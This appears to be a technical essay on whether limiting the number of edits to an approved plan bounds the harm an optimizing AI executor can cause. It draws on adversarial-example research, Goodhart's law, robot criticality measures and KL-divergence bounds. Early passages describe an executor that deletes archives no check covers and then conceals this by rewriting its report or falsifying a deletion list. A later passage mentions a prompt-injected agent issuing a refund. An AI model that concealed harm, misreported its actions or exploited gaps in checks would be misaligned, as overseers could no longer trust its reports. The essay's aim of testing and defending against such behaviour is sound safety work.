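An executor can cause an unnoticed harmful effect without trying to hide it. If the executor is indifferent to a side effect, its objective doesn't count the effect or whether people find out about it. If it means to conceal the effect, it achieves its objective better when people don't find out, so it prefers repairs whose effects they are likely to miss. The gain-per-edit argument doesn't assume any intention to deceive, so it applies in both cases.

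When an indifferent executor searches for a repair, the harmful repairs that survive are the ones whose harm no check covers. If a check detects harm, the repair fails or loses points, and the executor moves on to another. For example, it could free space on disk A by deleting the fresh backup, but it rejects that repair because the check in step 3 would fail. Deleting the archives doesn't make any check fail, so that repair survives the search and its harm can go unnoticed.

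The engineers can strengthen this filter without meaning to. If they lower the score for every side effect they discover, the executor learns to avoid those, and the side effects that remain are the ones the engineers haven't discovered. Side effects that appear late can also go unpenalized. The missing archives matter only when somebody needs them a month later, long after the migration was scored.

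A concealing executor could also use some of its edits to hide the harm, for example by replacing the final report with one that covers only the approved steps. By the standard count, replacing the report takes two edits and deleting the archives takes one, so a limit of three allows the executor to do both.

The engineers couldn't tell from one unnoticed deletion whether the executor was indifferent or concealing, and the two need different remedies. If the engineers require a list of everything the executor deleted, an indifferent executor gains nothing by leaving out the archives, so the list will probably expose the deletion. A concealing executor has a reason to falsify the list, so the engineers would need a record that it can't alter.

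### Adversarial examples

The slightly altered pictures that fool image recognition programs, known as *adversarial examples*, are the best-studied case of small changes with large effects. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed what became known as the linear explanation. Suppose a program multiplies each of a picture's $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, giving a score $w \cdot x$ for the picture $x$. An attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, which is too little for people to see. If $\eta$ is the list of changes, the score changes by $w \cdot \eta$. The attacker gets the largest increase by raising every pixel that has a positive weight and lowering every pixel that has a negative one:

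$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(w), \qquad w \cdot \eta = \epsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Each pixel contributes very little, but all the contributions point the same way, so their total grows with the number of pixels. If the attacker raises or lowers each pixel at random, the contributions mostly cancel. Their average is zero, and when the weights are of similar size, a typical total is about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. Choosing the changes therefore multiplies the effect by about $\sqrt{n}$, which is 50 for a picture with 2,500 pixels.

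Goodfellow and colleagues also found that training a program on random changes hardly prepares it for chosen ones. A program for reading handwritten digits misread 89.4% of the pictures they altered with a version of this method. When they trained the program on pictures with random changes of the same maximum size, it still misread between 86% and 90%, depending on the type of noise. Training it on chosen changes lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

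Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a version of the square-root gap for linear programs that sort inputs into two classes. They measured the length of a change in the same way as Jacobsen and colleagues did for the tennis ball. They then compared the shortest chosen change that switches the program's answer with the longest random change that leaves the answer alone at least 99% of the time. For inputs with $d$ dimensions (here, $d$ pixels), the second is longer than the first by a factor of at least

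$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{2 \ln (2 / 0.01)}} \approx 0.31 \sqrt{d}$$

With 2,500 dimensions, the factor is at least 15. Another test used a linear program that told handwritten fours from fives, with images scaled to a length of 1. The average chosen change needed a length of only 0.08, while random changes could reach 0.97.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to nonlinear programs whose boundary between one answer and another is nearly flat. They also found that an attacker who can search only $m$ random directions out of $d$ needs a change about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one possible. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long. On four neural networks, the measured averages were within about 10% of this prediction.

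Unlike the mathematics for linear programs, the linear explanation of why neural networks are vulnerable is not settled. It assumes that networks behave much like linear functions. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a way to compute exactly how a network responds along a straight line between two inputs, and used it to reject that assumption for several networks.

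Each part of an image attack has a counterpart in plan repair, but none of them matches exactly:

| Image attack | Plan repair | Where the parallel fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | Approved plan | A changed picture is still a picture, but many changed plans no longer work |
| Changed pixels | Edits | A pixel can change very slightly, while an edit can replace a whole step |
| Limit on the size of the change | Edit limit | The usual attack changes every pixel a little, while an edit limit allows a few changes of any size |
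| Attacker who wants a wrong answer | Optimizing repairer that wants a high score | The attacker seeks the harm, while the executor may be indifferent to it |
| The program's answer | The outcome in the world | An attacker can test thousands of pictures, while an executor without a good simulator may get one attempt |

The difference between limiting the size of changes and limiting their number matters most. Chosen changes can have a larger effect than random ones because they all push in the same direction, or because some changes matter more than others. The linear explanation relies on the first reason. Aligning $k$ changes of equal size multiplies their combined effect by about $\sqrt{k}$ compared with random directions, which is a factor of 50 for 2,500 pixels but only 1.7 for three edits. An edit limit is therefore quite good at preventing many small changes from adding up, but it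 does nothing about some edits mattering more than others, which is the whole source of the problem in the 100-step plan.

For the same reason, the result about searching 1% of the directions doesn't apply to plans. That result holds because each direction combines changes to many pixels, so even a few directions give the attacker some influence over the answer. But if an executor may edit only one randomly chosen step of the 100-step plan, there is a 99% chance that it can't edit the critical step.

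### Changing only a few pixels

An attack that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount, is a closer match for an edit limit. According to *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), networks that are vulnerable to the usual small changes may resist one-pixel changes, and vice versa, so resistance to one kind of attack is a poor guide to resistance to the other.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched for the single pixel and colour that would make a network misidentify a small picture. They succeeded on 68.7% of the pictures with one network, and on 86.5% when they could change three pixels. Cutting the limit from three pixels to one therefore removed about a fifth of the successes. That is far more than the 2% in the 100-step plan, but far less than the two-thirds cut in the number of pixels.

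They also compared their search with chance by trying 100 random one-pixel changes on each picture and counting a success if any of them worked. On the same network, the random changes succeeded on 49.7% of the pictures, so pixels that could change the network's answer were common and the search added relatively little. On another network, VGG16, random changes succeeded on 15.6% and the search on 63.5%. How much an optimizer gains over chance therefore depends heavily on the system it is working on. These pictures came from a collection that included many blurred, clipped or otherwise altered images. On a cleaner collection, using only pictures that the networks had identified correctly, the one-pixel search succeeded on 23% to 35%.

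Attacks have since become much stronger. A standard network gave the right answer on only 6.0% of the test pictures after the method from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* changed five of 1,024 pixels, and on 0.1% after it changed ten. Two networks trained to resist such attacks gave the right answer on 34.8% and 58.0% of the pictures, even after changes to 20 pixels. Designers can apparently make a system much less sensitive to small changes, although these two networks still failed on many pictures.

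### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimization can break the link between a proxy and the goal it stands for. In its basic model, a "regulator" can't measure the goal directly, so it sets a threshold on the proxy and permits everything that passes. An edit limit fits this model closely. The regulator is whoever sets the limit, the goal is a small effect, the proxy is the number of edits, and the threshold is the limit itself.

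The *regressional* form occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. An executor looking for the repair with the fewest edits will tend to find repairs whose edit count understates their effect, such as the deletion of the archives. The executor's own estimate of the score has the same problem. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives an example from two networks trained to resist attacks. Pixels were ranked by how much changing them should help the attack, but changing the top 0.1% made it slightly worse on average. An executor that can't test a repair before running it may likewise choose one mainly because it has overestimated the benefits.

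In the *extremal* form, the proxy works in ordinary conditions but fails in unusual ones. People may have learned that small edits have small effects by watching ordinary repairs, such as replacing one hotel with another in the same city. An executor that searches billions of plans for the highest score can find repairs that use an ordinary number of edits, but of a kind those people have never seen.

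The *causal* form occurs when an intervention breaks the connection between the proxy and the goal. One version is to change only the measurement, as an executor does when it puts the twelve archive deletions into one script. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term for interventions by the regulator. When another agent intervenes in response to the regulator's incentives, they call it a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

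In the *adversarial* form, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the breakdown. Even an indifferent executor qualifies, because it pursues its score, while the engineers want a working migration with no unpleasant surprises. A concealing executor fits a narrower version, in which the agent knows how the regulator will use the proxy and chooses its actions accordingly.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the forms often occur together, as they do under an edit limit. The problem is adversarial because an executor with its own objective chooses the repair. It is often also extremal because the executor's search goes beyond the repairs that led people to trust small edits. How bad the result is depends on how unequal the leverages are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that pushing a proxy too far can be useless if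 very large gaps between proxy and goal are rare enough, but can be harmful if they are more common.

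## Testing how much can go wrong inside the limit

Anyone who can simulate a plan can measure how unequal its leverages are before relying on an edit limit. The test compares the effects of random edits with those of the worst edits the limit permits:

1. Fix the approved plan, the actions the executor may use, the way of counting edits and the limit.
2. List the outcomes that matter, including ones the goal doesn't mention, such as whether older backups survive.
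3. Build a simulator that carries out a plan and records all of these outcomes.
4. Break the plan in ways it could really break, such as a full disk, then apply random edits within the limit and record their effects.
5. Search for the permitted edits with the most harmful effect.
6. Compare the two results, both overall and for each step of the plan.

The search in step 5 is worth running a second time, looking for the highest score instead of the greatest harm. This shows what an optimizing repairer would probably choose, rather than the worst that the limit allows. If only the search for harm finds a disaster, people are relying on the executor's objective as well as on the edit limit.

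### Every permitted repair of the database plan

For a short plan, a program can try every permitted repair. In the database example, disk A is full and seven steps remain. Suppose the executor has three new actions: back up to disk B, check the backup on disk B, and delete the archives. Each edit removes a remaining step, replaces one with a new action, or inserts a new action anywhere. The executor may use each new action once. A repair works if every action can run when its turn comes and, at the end, users are on the new server, the old database is gone, and the report has gone out.

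A limit of one edit allows 52 edited plans: 7 removals, 21 replacements and 24 insertions. Only one works, and it deletes the archives before making the backup. Replacing step 2 with a backup to disk B fails because step 3 still looks for a backup on disk A.

With a limit of two edits, there are 943 edited plans, and 18 of them work:

| Repair | Number of plans | Archives survive? |
|---|---|---|
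| Delete the archives, then follow the approved plan | 1 | No |
| Delete the archives and add an extra backup on disk B | 7 | No |
| Delete the archives and drop one of the two checks | 4 | No |
| Delete the archives and make no backup on disk A | 3 | No |
| Make no backup at all | 1 | Yes |
| Back up to disk B without checking the backup | 1 | Yes |
| Back up to disk B and check the backup | 1 | Yes |

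Fifteen of the 18 repairs delete the archives, although seven of those differ only in when they make the extra backup. Only one repair keeps the archives and makes a checked backup. If the engineers add a checked backup to the goal, 11 repairs still work, and 10 of them delete the archives. A simulator that doesn't track the archives would rate those 10 as no more harmful than the move to disk B.

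Random choice and deliberate search give similar results here because most of the working repairs are harmful. The comparison in step 6 therefore isn't enough, and testers also have to compare both results with the largest effect they are willing to accept.

Trying every allowed edit soon becomes impractical as the limit rises. In the earlier example of a 200-step plan with 49 alternatives for each step, a simulator that takes one second per plan could try every replacement of one step in under three hours, but trying every replacement of two steps would take about a year and a half.

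### Searching longer plans

Engineers who test self-driving cars and aircraft systems face the same problem, and they search for failures instead of testing every case. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* describes three aims: finding any disturbance that causes a failure, finding the likeliest one, and estimating how probable failure is. Finding any failure matters most for an edit limit, because the other two aims need a model of how often each disturbance occurs, and an optimizing repairer doesn't choose its edits by chance.

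Random trials can miss rare failures almost entirely. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that random sensor errors rarely make a commercial driving system crash, because a reliable system fails only under a small and unlikely set of errors. Its method trains an adversary to focus on that set. The method also rewards the adversary for choosing likely errors, but a test of an edit limit should leave out that reward.

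Agents built on language models are harder to map step by step because their later steps depend on the earlier ones. *CausalFlow* therefore re-runs everything after a changed step. The same agent may also act differently each time, so *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps the steps before a chosen point fixed, lets the agent choose again at that point, runs the rest many times, and measures how the share of bad outcomes changes.

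Re-running from an early, irrelevant step also gives the agent another chance at the later step that mattered, so the early step falsely appears to affect the outcome. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome. In one example, an agent reads a message with hidden instructions, decides to issue a refund and then issues it. The critical step is the decision, although issuing the refund looks more like the mistake.

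Testing one step at a time can also mislead when two steps cause harm only together. The second step looks fully responsible if the first is fixed as bad, but may look irrelevant if the first is redrawn. Shah averages each step's contribution over all combinations of fixed and redrawn steps. In a simulated case with a known answer, where two steps had a combined effect of 0.91, this method attributed 0.44 to one and 0.45 to the other.

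To find the worst alternative the limit permits, testers have to force particular actions, which Shah's software allows, because letting the agent choose again only samples its usual alternatives. They also need simulated tools, because repeating a real refund or deletion hundreds of times would do damage. *CausalFlow* and *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) look for changes that turn a failed run into a successful one. A test of an edit limit instead starts with a plan that people approved and looks for permitted changes that make it harmful.

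### SCRIM: training an adversary against a robot

A robot controlled by a neural network follows a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, rather than a written list of steps. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SCRIM (State Criticality Measure), a way to find the critical moments of such a policy.

They first train a policy to imitate demonstrations of a task, then freeze it. Next, they train an adversary, a second policy that can only add a small disturbance $\delta$ to each action. If $\pi(s)$ is the frozen policy's action in state $s$, the robot carries out

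$$a = \pi(s) + \delta, \qquad |\delta_j| \le \epsilon_j$$

where $\epsilon_j$ is the largest disturbance allowed in direction $j$. The adversary gets a reward of −1 when the robot succeeds and 0 when it doesn't, so it does best by making the robot fail. Training also produces a *critic*, $\bar{Q}(s, a)$, which estimates the reward still to come after action $a$ in state $s$. A higher value means that failure is more likely.

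The criticality of a state is the largest increase in this value that a permitted disturbance can cause:

$$C_\epsilon(s) = \max_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon_j} \bar{Q}(s, \pi_E(s) + \delta) - \bar{Q}(s, \pi_E(s))$$

Here $\pi_E(s)$ is the action in the demonstration. If a permitted disturbance raises the critic's estimate from −0.9 to −0.3, the state scores at least 0.6. If no permitted disturbance raises it much, the score is near zero. In practice, Ciftci and colleagues use the trained adversary's disturbance instead of the one that raises the estimate most, so a weak adversary can make a critical state look safe. The critic's estimates also include the effects of later disturbances, so a state's score isn't exactly the effect of one isolated edit.

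The four simulated tasks were stacking cubes, turning a faucet, inserting a peg and hammering a nail. To check the scores, Ciftci and colleagues disturbed the robot at only a fraction of its steps. They compared the adversary at high-scoring steps, the adversary at random steps, and random noise of the same maximum size at high-scoring steps. The last three columns below give the drop in success rate in percentage points, with 100 runs per condition. Actions are on a scale from −1 to 1.

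| Task | Largest disturbance | Steps disturbed | Adversary, high-scoring steps | Adversary, random steps | Random noise, high-scoring steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 0.005 | 5% | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Turn faucet | 0.005 | 5% | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Insert peg | 0.002 | 30% | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Hammer nail | 0.20 | 10% | 20 | 1 | 3 |

The adversary did at least twice as much damage at high-scoring steps as at random ones, while random noise did almost none, even at the high-scoring steps. The disturbances were the same in size and number, so neither explains the difference. With 100 runs per condition, a gap of seven points could partly be chance, but the gap is in the same direction in all four tasks.

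SCRIM limits the size of each disturbance, whereas an edit limit limits how many steps may change. Testers could adapt SCRIM by giving the adversary a fixed number of interventions per run and letting it replace an action with any other permitted action.

### Why a critical moment can look uneventful

In the hammering task, SCRIM's score peaked just before the robot grasped the hammer, while the gripper was lining up over the handle. A small error at this seemingly uneventful moment can prevent a firm grip, and the hammer then falls. The robot can usually correct an error of similar size earlier, while it is still reaching for the hammer, and if the gripper is well aligned, the grasp itself tolerates small errors.

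Ciftci and colleagues compared SCRIM with four simpler scores, and all of them missed this peak:

- **Distance to the object** rose as the gripper approached the hammer but then stayed flat, so it couldn't tell the later moments apart.
- **Size of the movement**, on the theory that delicate work needs small movements, spiked at every change of phase, whether or not the change was critical.
- **Variance in value**, meaning how much the expected result varies across all possible actions, peaked while the robot was in contact with objects.
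- **Best value minus average value** also peaked during contact.

The last two scores cover every action the robot could take, including violent ones far outside the permitted range. They measure how badly the robot could do if it acted arbitrarily, rather than with a small error. A test of an edit limit should instead cover only the repairs the limit permits.

Training with SCRIM's scores gave further evidence that it finds moments that matter. When Ciftci and colleagues retrained the policies with more weight on high-scoring moments, the average success rate across the four tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%. With the best of the simpler scores it reached 49.2%, and weighting by distance to the object lowered it to 2.0%. Peg insertion didn't improve with SCRIM (26% before, 25% after). On a real robot, the same method raised success from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging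 a roll of tape on a hook, with 25 trials each. In the real-robot tasks, the adversary could shift the gripper by at most 7 millimetres in each direction, and it needed only 50 practice runs for the cubes and 150 for the tape.

### Safety margins

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the average effect of random mistakes instead of the worst case. Their *true criticality* is the reward an agent can expect to lose if, starting at time $t$, it takes $n$ random actions in a row before returning to its policy $\pi$:

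$$c(t, n; \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R]$$

Here $R$ is the total reward from time $t$ on, with later rewards counting for less, and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the policy with the random actions inserted. The *safety margin* is the largest $n$ for which inserting any number of random actions up to $n$ keeps the expected loss within a chosen tolerance.

Computing true criticality takes many simulated runs, which is too slow to do while an agent is working. Grushin and colleagues therefore use a quick score adapted from *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017). The score measures how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite. They use simulated runs to work out, with 95% confidence, how large the loss could be at each value of this score, and convert that into a margin.

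They tested this on the video games Pong and Beamrider. One Beamrider agent had an average margin of 9.2 random actions, but only 2.5 just before it lost a life. Its quick score just before the loss was in the top 5% in 47% of cases, compared with 22% for a second agent. Human supervisors could catch many of the dangerous moments by watching a small part of the game, but they would miss at least half.

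A safety margin resembles an edit limit that changes at each step according to the likely effect. This is better than using one number for the whole plan, but it assumes that mistakes are random. Suppose an agent has 50 possible actions at some step, one of which loses 1,000 points while the others lose nothing. A random action loses 20 points on average, so a tolerance of 25 permits it. An optimizing repairer with a reason to choose the bad action would lose the full 1,000.

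Grushin and colleagues preferred random actions because the action that an agent rates worst may not be the worst, so using its ratings could understate the danger. An independent search doesn't use those ratings, but it requires more simulation.

### How few altered steps are enough

In earlier work, Lin and colleagues tried to find how few time steps an attacker needs to alter to disrupt a game-playing agent. They changed what agents saw in five Atari games, which led them to choose bad actions. Altering about 25% of the time steps, chosen because the agent strongly preferred one action at those moments, reduced its reward as much as altering all of them.

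Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, needed to alter far fewer steps because they predicted the consequences of each alteration instead of relying on the agent's preferences. Altering one step was enough to make a simulated racing car crash or lose control. Pong and Breakout required two altered steps, and four simulated robot tasks required between one and five. The older preference score tended to select straight stretches of road, where the driving agent had strong preferences because it was earning rewards quickly. It missed the steps near the corner, where steering errors were more dangerous.

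However, critical moments can be hard to find. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several attacks at selected moments did less damage than a simple attack at every step, partly because they didn't reliably identify the critical moments. An executor with a poor model of its surroundings would have the same problem, so it might not find a disastrous edit even if one exists.

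### Small shifts that accumulate

Some failures have no single critical step. In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) studied *world-action models*, which control robots and also learn to predict how the scene will develop. They made small changes to the camera images each time a simulated robot planned its next movements. This reduced one model's success rate on 40 tasks from 96.5% to 43.1%.

The robot usually failed gradually, without one obvious mistake. In a typical failed run, it began sensibly and approached the right objects, then drifted, knocked things over and failed to grasp the second object. Across the tests, the shifts in its actions added up over time, and the total was much larger in failed runs than in successful ones. In such a case, a map of each step's separate effect could show nothing alarming.

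Even random errors can accumulate. In the cube-stacking task, Ciftci and colleagues found that random noise at every step reduced success from 72% to 24%, while noise of the same size at only the highest-scoring 5% of steps reduced it by one percentage point. An edit limit gives some protection because it prevents the executor from changing every step. *ARB4WM* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use learned models of their surroundings, disturbs the agents only once every few frames to measure how infrequent disturbances can be and still destabilize them.

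Two loopholes weaken that protection. If each repair is compared with the latest version of the plan instead of the approved one, ten repairs of two edits each could change twenty steps. A single edit can also affect many later actions, for example by lowering a robot's grip strength for the rest of the job. Testers should therefore simulate whole jobs with several breakdowns and record the total effect at the end.

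### Reading the result

A large gap between random edits and edits found by search means that the edit count doesn't keep effects small. Lowering the limit may then help little, as in the 100-step plan, but the step-by-step map shows which steps need protection.

A small gap may mean that the leverages really are similar, that most permitted repairs are harmful, as in the database example, or that the search was too weak to find the worst edits. The results from Li and colleagues show how much the strength of the search matters. One of their models succeeded 98.1% of the time when undisturbed. Random changes to its camera images reduced this to 71.0%, and a search with access only to the robot's planned actions reduced it to 61.5%. A search with access to the model's internal calculations reduced it to 49.2% under the same limit on the size of the changes. Testers who used only the weaker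 search would have underestimated the damage, and even the stronger one may not have found the worst case.

SCRIM's adversary had a similar weakness when Ciftci and colleagues stopped its training halfway. In three of the four tasks, disturbing the high-scoring steps reduced success by only one to five points, no more than the fully trained adversary did by disturbing random steps. A tester with only the half-trained version could have concluded that these tasks had no critical moments.

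For these reasons, a search that finds no harmful repair proves little. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) likewise says that searching for failures in ships' control systems can reveal unsafe behaviour but can't formally prove them safe. Trying every permitted repair removes the uncertainty about the search, but the simulator may still leave out the effect that matters. The executor that runs the plan may also search better than the testers did, particularly if its developers replace it with a newer model after the test.

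An imperfect simulator can still be useful. Ciftci and colleagues rebuilt their real cube-stacking task in simulation and found that the scores correlated with those from the real robot. Both sets of scores peaked around grasping and placing. But both versions measured whether the robot stacked the cube. If the simulator had left out a glass next to the cube, it couldn't have shown which movements might break the glass.

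Testers can check the search by planting a harmful repair, much as Shah checked the replay method on simulated cases with known causes. If the search misses the planted repair, they need a better search before drawing any conclusion from a clean result. If the search finds it, that is weaker evidence that the search works, because testers can only plant kinds of harm they have already thought of.

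## Which kinds of closeness bound an effect

Even a thorough search can miss a harmful repair, but a mathematical bound covers every permitted repair, including those nobody simulated, as long as its assumptions hold. In the formulas below, $h(p)$ is the expected harm from carrying out plan $p$, including harm to things the goal doesn't mention.

### The worst single edit

The simplest bound uses the edit count. Suppose no single edit can change the harm by more than $L$. An executor that makes $k$ edits could make them one at a time, passing through plans $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_k$. Here $p_0$ is the approved plan, $p_k$ is the repaired one, and each plan is one edit away from the one before. The total change in harm is the sum of the changes along the way:

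$$h(p_k) - h(p_0) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left[ h(p_i) - h(p_{i-1}) \right] \le kL$$

The last step holds because each of the $k$ terms is at most $L$. The bound doesn't depend on how the executor chose its edits, so it covers an optimizing executor as well as a random one. It doesn't include any harm from the breakdown itself.

In the earlier 100-step plan, $L$ is 1,000 because of the one critical step. A limit of three edits gives a bound of 3,000, and a limit of one, the smallest that allows a repair, gives 1,000. Protecting the critical step reduces $L$ to 10 and the three-edit bound to 30. Giving each step its own maximum and adding the $k$ largest also tightens the bound. For three edits without that protection, this gives 1,000 + 10 + 10 = 1,020, the true worst case in that plan.

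$L$ has to cover edits to plans that the executor has already changed, so testing single edits to the approved plan isn't enough to establish it. Suppose losing the database is a harm of 1,000. The approved copying method produces a faulty copy once in a million runs, a faster method produces one in a hundred, and the check catches every fault. Skipping the check raises the expected harm by 0.001, and switching to the faster method adds nothing while the check remains. Making both edits raises the expected harm to 10, even though the single-edit tests would put $L$ at 0.001 and limit the increase from two edits to 0.002.

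Some intermediate plans may not work at all. If the executor has moved the backup to disk B but hasn't yet changed the check, the migration stops while users are waiting, and $L$ has to cover that harm too. Counting the two changes as one edit avoids the problem.

Trying every permitted repair would reveal the worst case directly, and testing every edit to every permitted plan would take at least as much simulation. The bound is therefore most useful when $L$ can be limited without testing. For example, if every approved step has a fixed price and the executor's account blocks any payment above $100, replacing or adding one step can't increase spending by more than $100.

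### Total variation

The other bounds compare probabilities instead of counting edits. They require a *base policy*, a trusted policy that the executor has to stay close to. Let $Q(p)$ be the probability that the base policy carries out plan $p$, and let $P(p)$ be the executor's probability of doing so. The *total variation distance* between them is

$$TV(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_p |P(p) - Q(p)|$$

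This is the amount of probability that has to move from some plans to others to turn $Q$ into $P$. If harm is always between 0 and $M$, moving a probability of 0.01 can add at most $0.01M$ to the expected harm. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h] - \mathbb{E}_Q[h] \le M \cdot TV(P, Q)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_P$ and $\mathbb{E}_Q$ are averages under the two policies. An executor that follows the base policy in 99 cases out of 100 can therefore add at most 1% of $M$, even if it does the most harmful thing possible in the remaining case.

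The bound is useless when the base policy always runs the same approved plan. If the executor always runs that plan with one extra line in a log, the two policies never run the same plan. The distance between them is therefore 1 and the bound is $M$, the same as for an executor that deletes the archives. Measures based on the ratio $P(p)/Q(p)$ do no better, because the base policy gives the repaired plan zero probability, which makes the ratio infinite.

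### From one plan to a distribution of plans

To make these bounds useful, people have to approve a base policy for repairs as well as a list of steps. The base policy has to give a probability to each reasonable repair for each kind of breakdown. It could come from records of how engineers handled full disks, or from a generative model trained on such records.

Suppose those engineers moved the backup to another disk in 90% of cases, asked for help in 9%, and deleted old archives in 1%. An executor that always moves the backup has a total variation distance of 0.1 from this policy, while one that always deletes the archives has a distance of 0.99. Counting steps made deletion the closer option, but this measure puts it much further away because the engineers' habits reflect knowledge about archives that the eight steps leave out. If the engineers had usually deleted archives to save space,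 the ranking would be reversed.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting a language model to describe how a good person would carry out the task. One risk it raises is that the model might imitate someone who only claims to be good. People would need to be able to draw many plans from such a model without getting a dangerous one.

The guarantee also changes from covering one repair to covering an average. Reviewers who approve a fixed plan know which steps will run, but if they approve a distribution, they know at most how much harm to expect over many runs, and any particular run can still go badly.

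Rare disasters are the hardest case for such averages. Suppose a repair causes a harm of $10^6$ and the base policy chooses it with probability $10^{-9}$, so the expected harm is 0.001. An executor that raises the probability to $10^{-3}$ raises the expected harm to 1,000. The total variation distance is about 0.001, so the bound on the increase is about $10^6 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000$, which is nearly exact. But guaranteeing an increase below 1 would require a distance below $10^{-6}$, and the executor could then hardly ever depart from the base policy.

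### KL divergence and heavy tails

Developers of language models often use a different measure, the *KL divergence*:

$$D_{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_p P(p) \ln \frac{P(p)}{Q(p)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a *reward model* trained on people's judgments scores a language model's answers. Developers penalize the trained model's KL divergence from its base policy to keep the two close, which they hope will limit the damage from errors in the reward model.

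For the rare disaster, with everything else scaled down in proportion, the divergence is

$$10^{-3} \ln \frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-9}} + 0.999 \ln \frac{0.999}{1 - 10^{-9}} \approx 0.0138 - 0.0010 \approx 0.013 \text{ nats}$$

This is about the same as the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 58% of the time. The disaster has become a million times more likely, but KL divergence takes the logarithm of that ratio, about 13.8, and multiplies the logarithm by the new probability of one in a thousand.

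How bad this can get depends on how quickly larger harms become rarer. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

It is *light-tailed* if that probability falls at least exponentially fast. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a quantity is heavy-tailed under $Q$, there are distributions as close to $Q$ in KL divergence as anyone likes whose average is as large as anyone likes. They choose a threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of all outcomes above it to $c/t$. Since each of those outcomes is larger than $t$, together they contribute at least $c$ to the average. The divergence is at most roughly

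$$-\frac{c}{t} \ln \Pr_Q(X > t)$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ rises, while the contribution to the average stays at $c$ or more. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the tail is light, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average, and the increase in the average shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

The following table applies this to harm. Each row adds about 1,000 to the expected harm. Under the base policy, a harm ten times as large is a hundred times rarer in the heavy-tailed case, while in the light-tailed case a harm becomes a billion times rarer with each additional million.

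| Size of harm | New probability | Heavy tail: base probability | Heavy tail: KL divergence | Light tail: base probability | Light tail: KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 0.013 | $10^{-9}$ | 0.013 |
| $10^7$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-11}$ | 0.0015 | $10^{-90}$ | 0.020 |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-13}$ | 0.00017 | $10^{-900}$ | 0.021 |

With the heavy tail, an executor can add the same expected harm with less and less divergence by making ever larger disasters slightly more likely. This doesn't work with the light tail, because larger disasters are too improbable under the base policy.

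Kwa and colleagues mainly study reward, which they model as true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and usefulness isn't, some policies with almost no KL divergence from the base policy get an enormous reward but are no more useful than it. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They also prove that if error and usefulness are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises expected usefulness without limit. These results agree with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's finding that the tail of the gap between proxy and goal determines how harmful optimization becomes.

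Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice. In earlier experiments, optimizing against a reward model eventually made answers worse, which shouldn't happen if the error is light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the features that produce large errors may also make answers less useful.

They also measured the tails of two reward models' scores. The first model's scores on 30,000 random sequences of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. The second, Starling 7B-alpha, gave similar results on 16,000 sequences from a language model, but its scores on random sequences were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring sequences also found little to exploit. The language model was so unlikely to write the best one that producing it 1% of the time would mean a divergence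 of about 13 nats, and doing so would raise the average score by only about 0.02.

This is good news about those reward models, but it is weak evidence about plan repairs. The tests measured scores for text rather than harm from actions, and Kwa and colleagues point out that heavy tails are common elsewhere, such as in financial returns. Sampling is also unlikely to reveal very rare outcomes. In 30,000 samples, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion event is about 0.003%.

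### Finite harms

Real harm is always finite. A company, for example, can lose only the data it has. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution with finitely many values can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but for practical purposes they count it as heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well.

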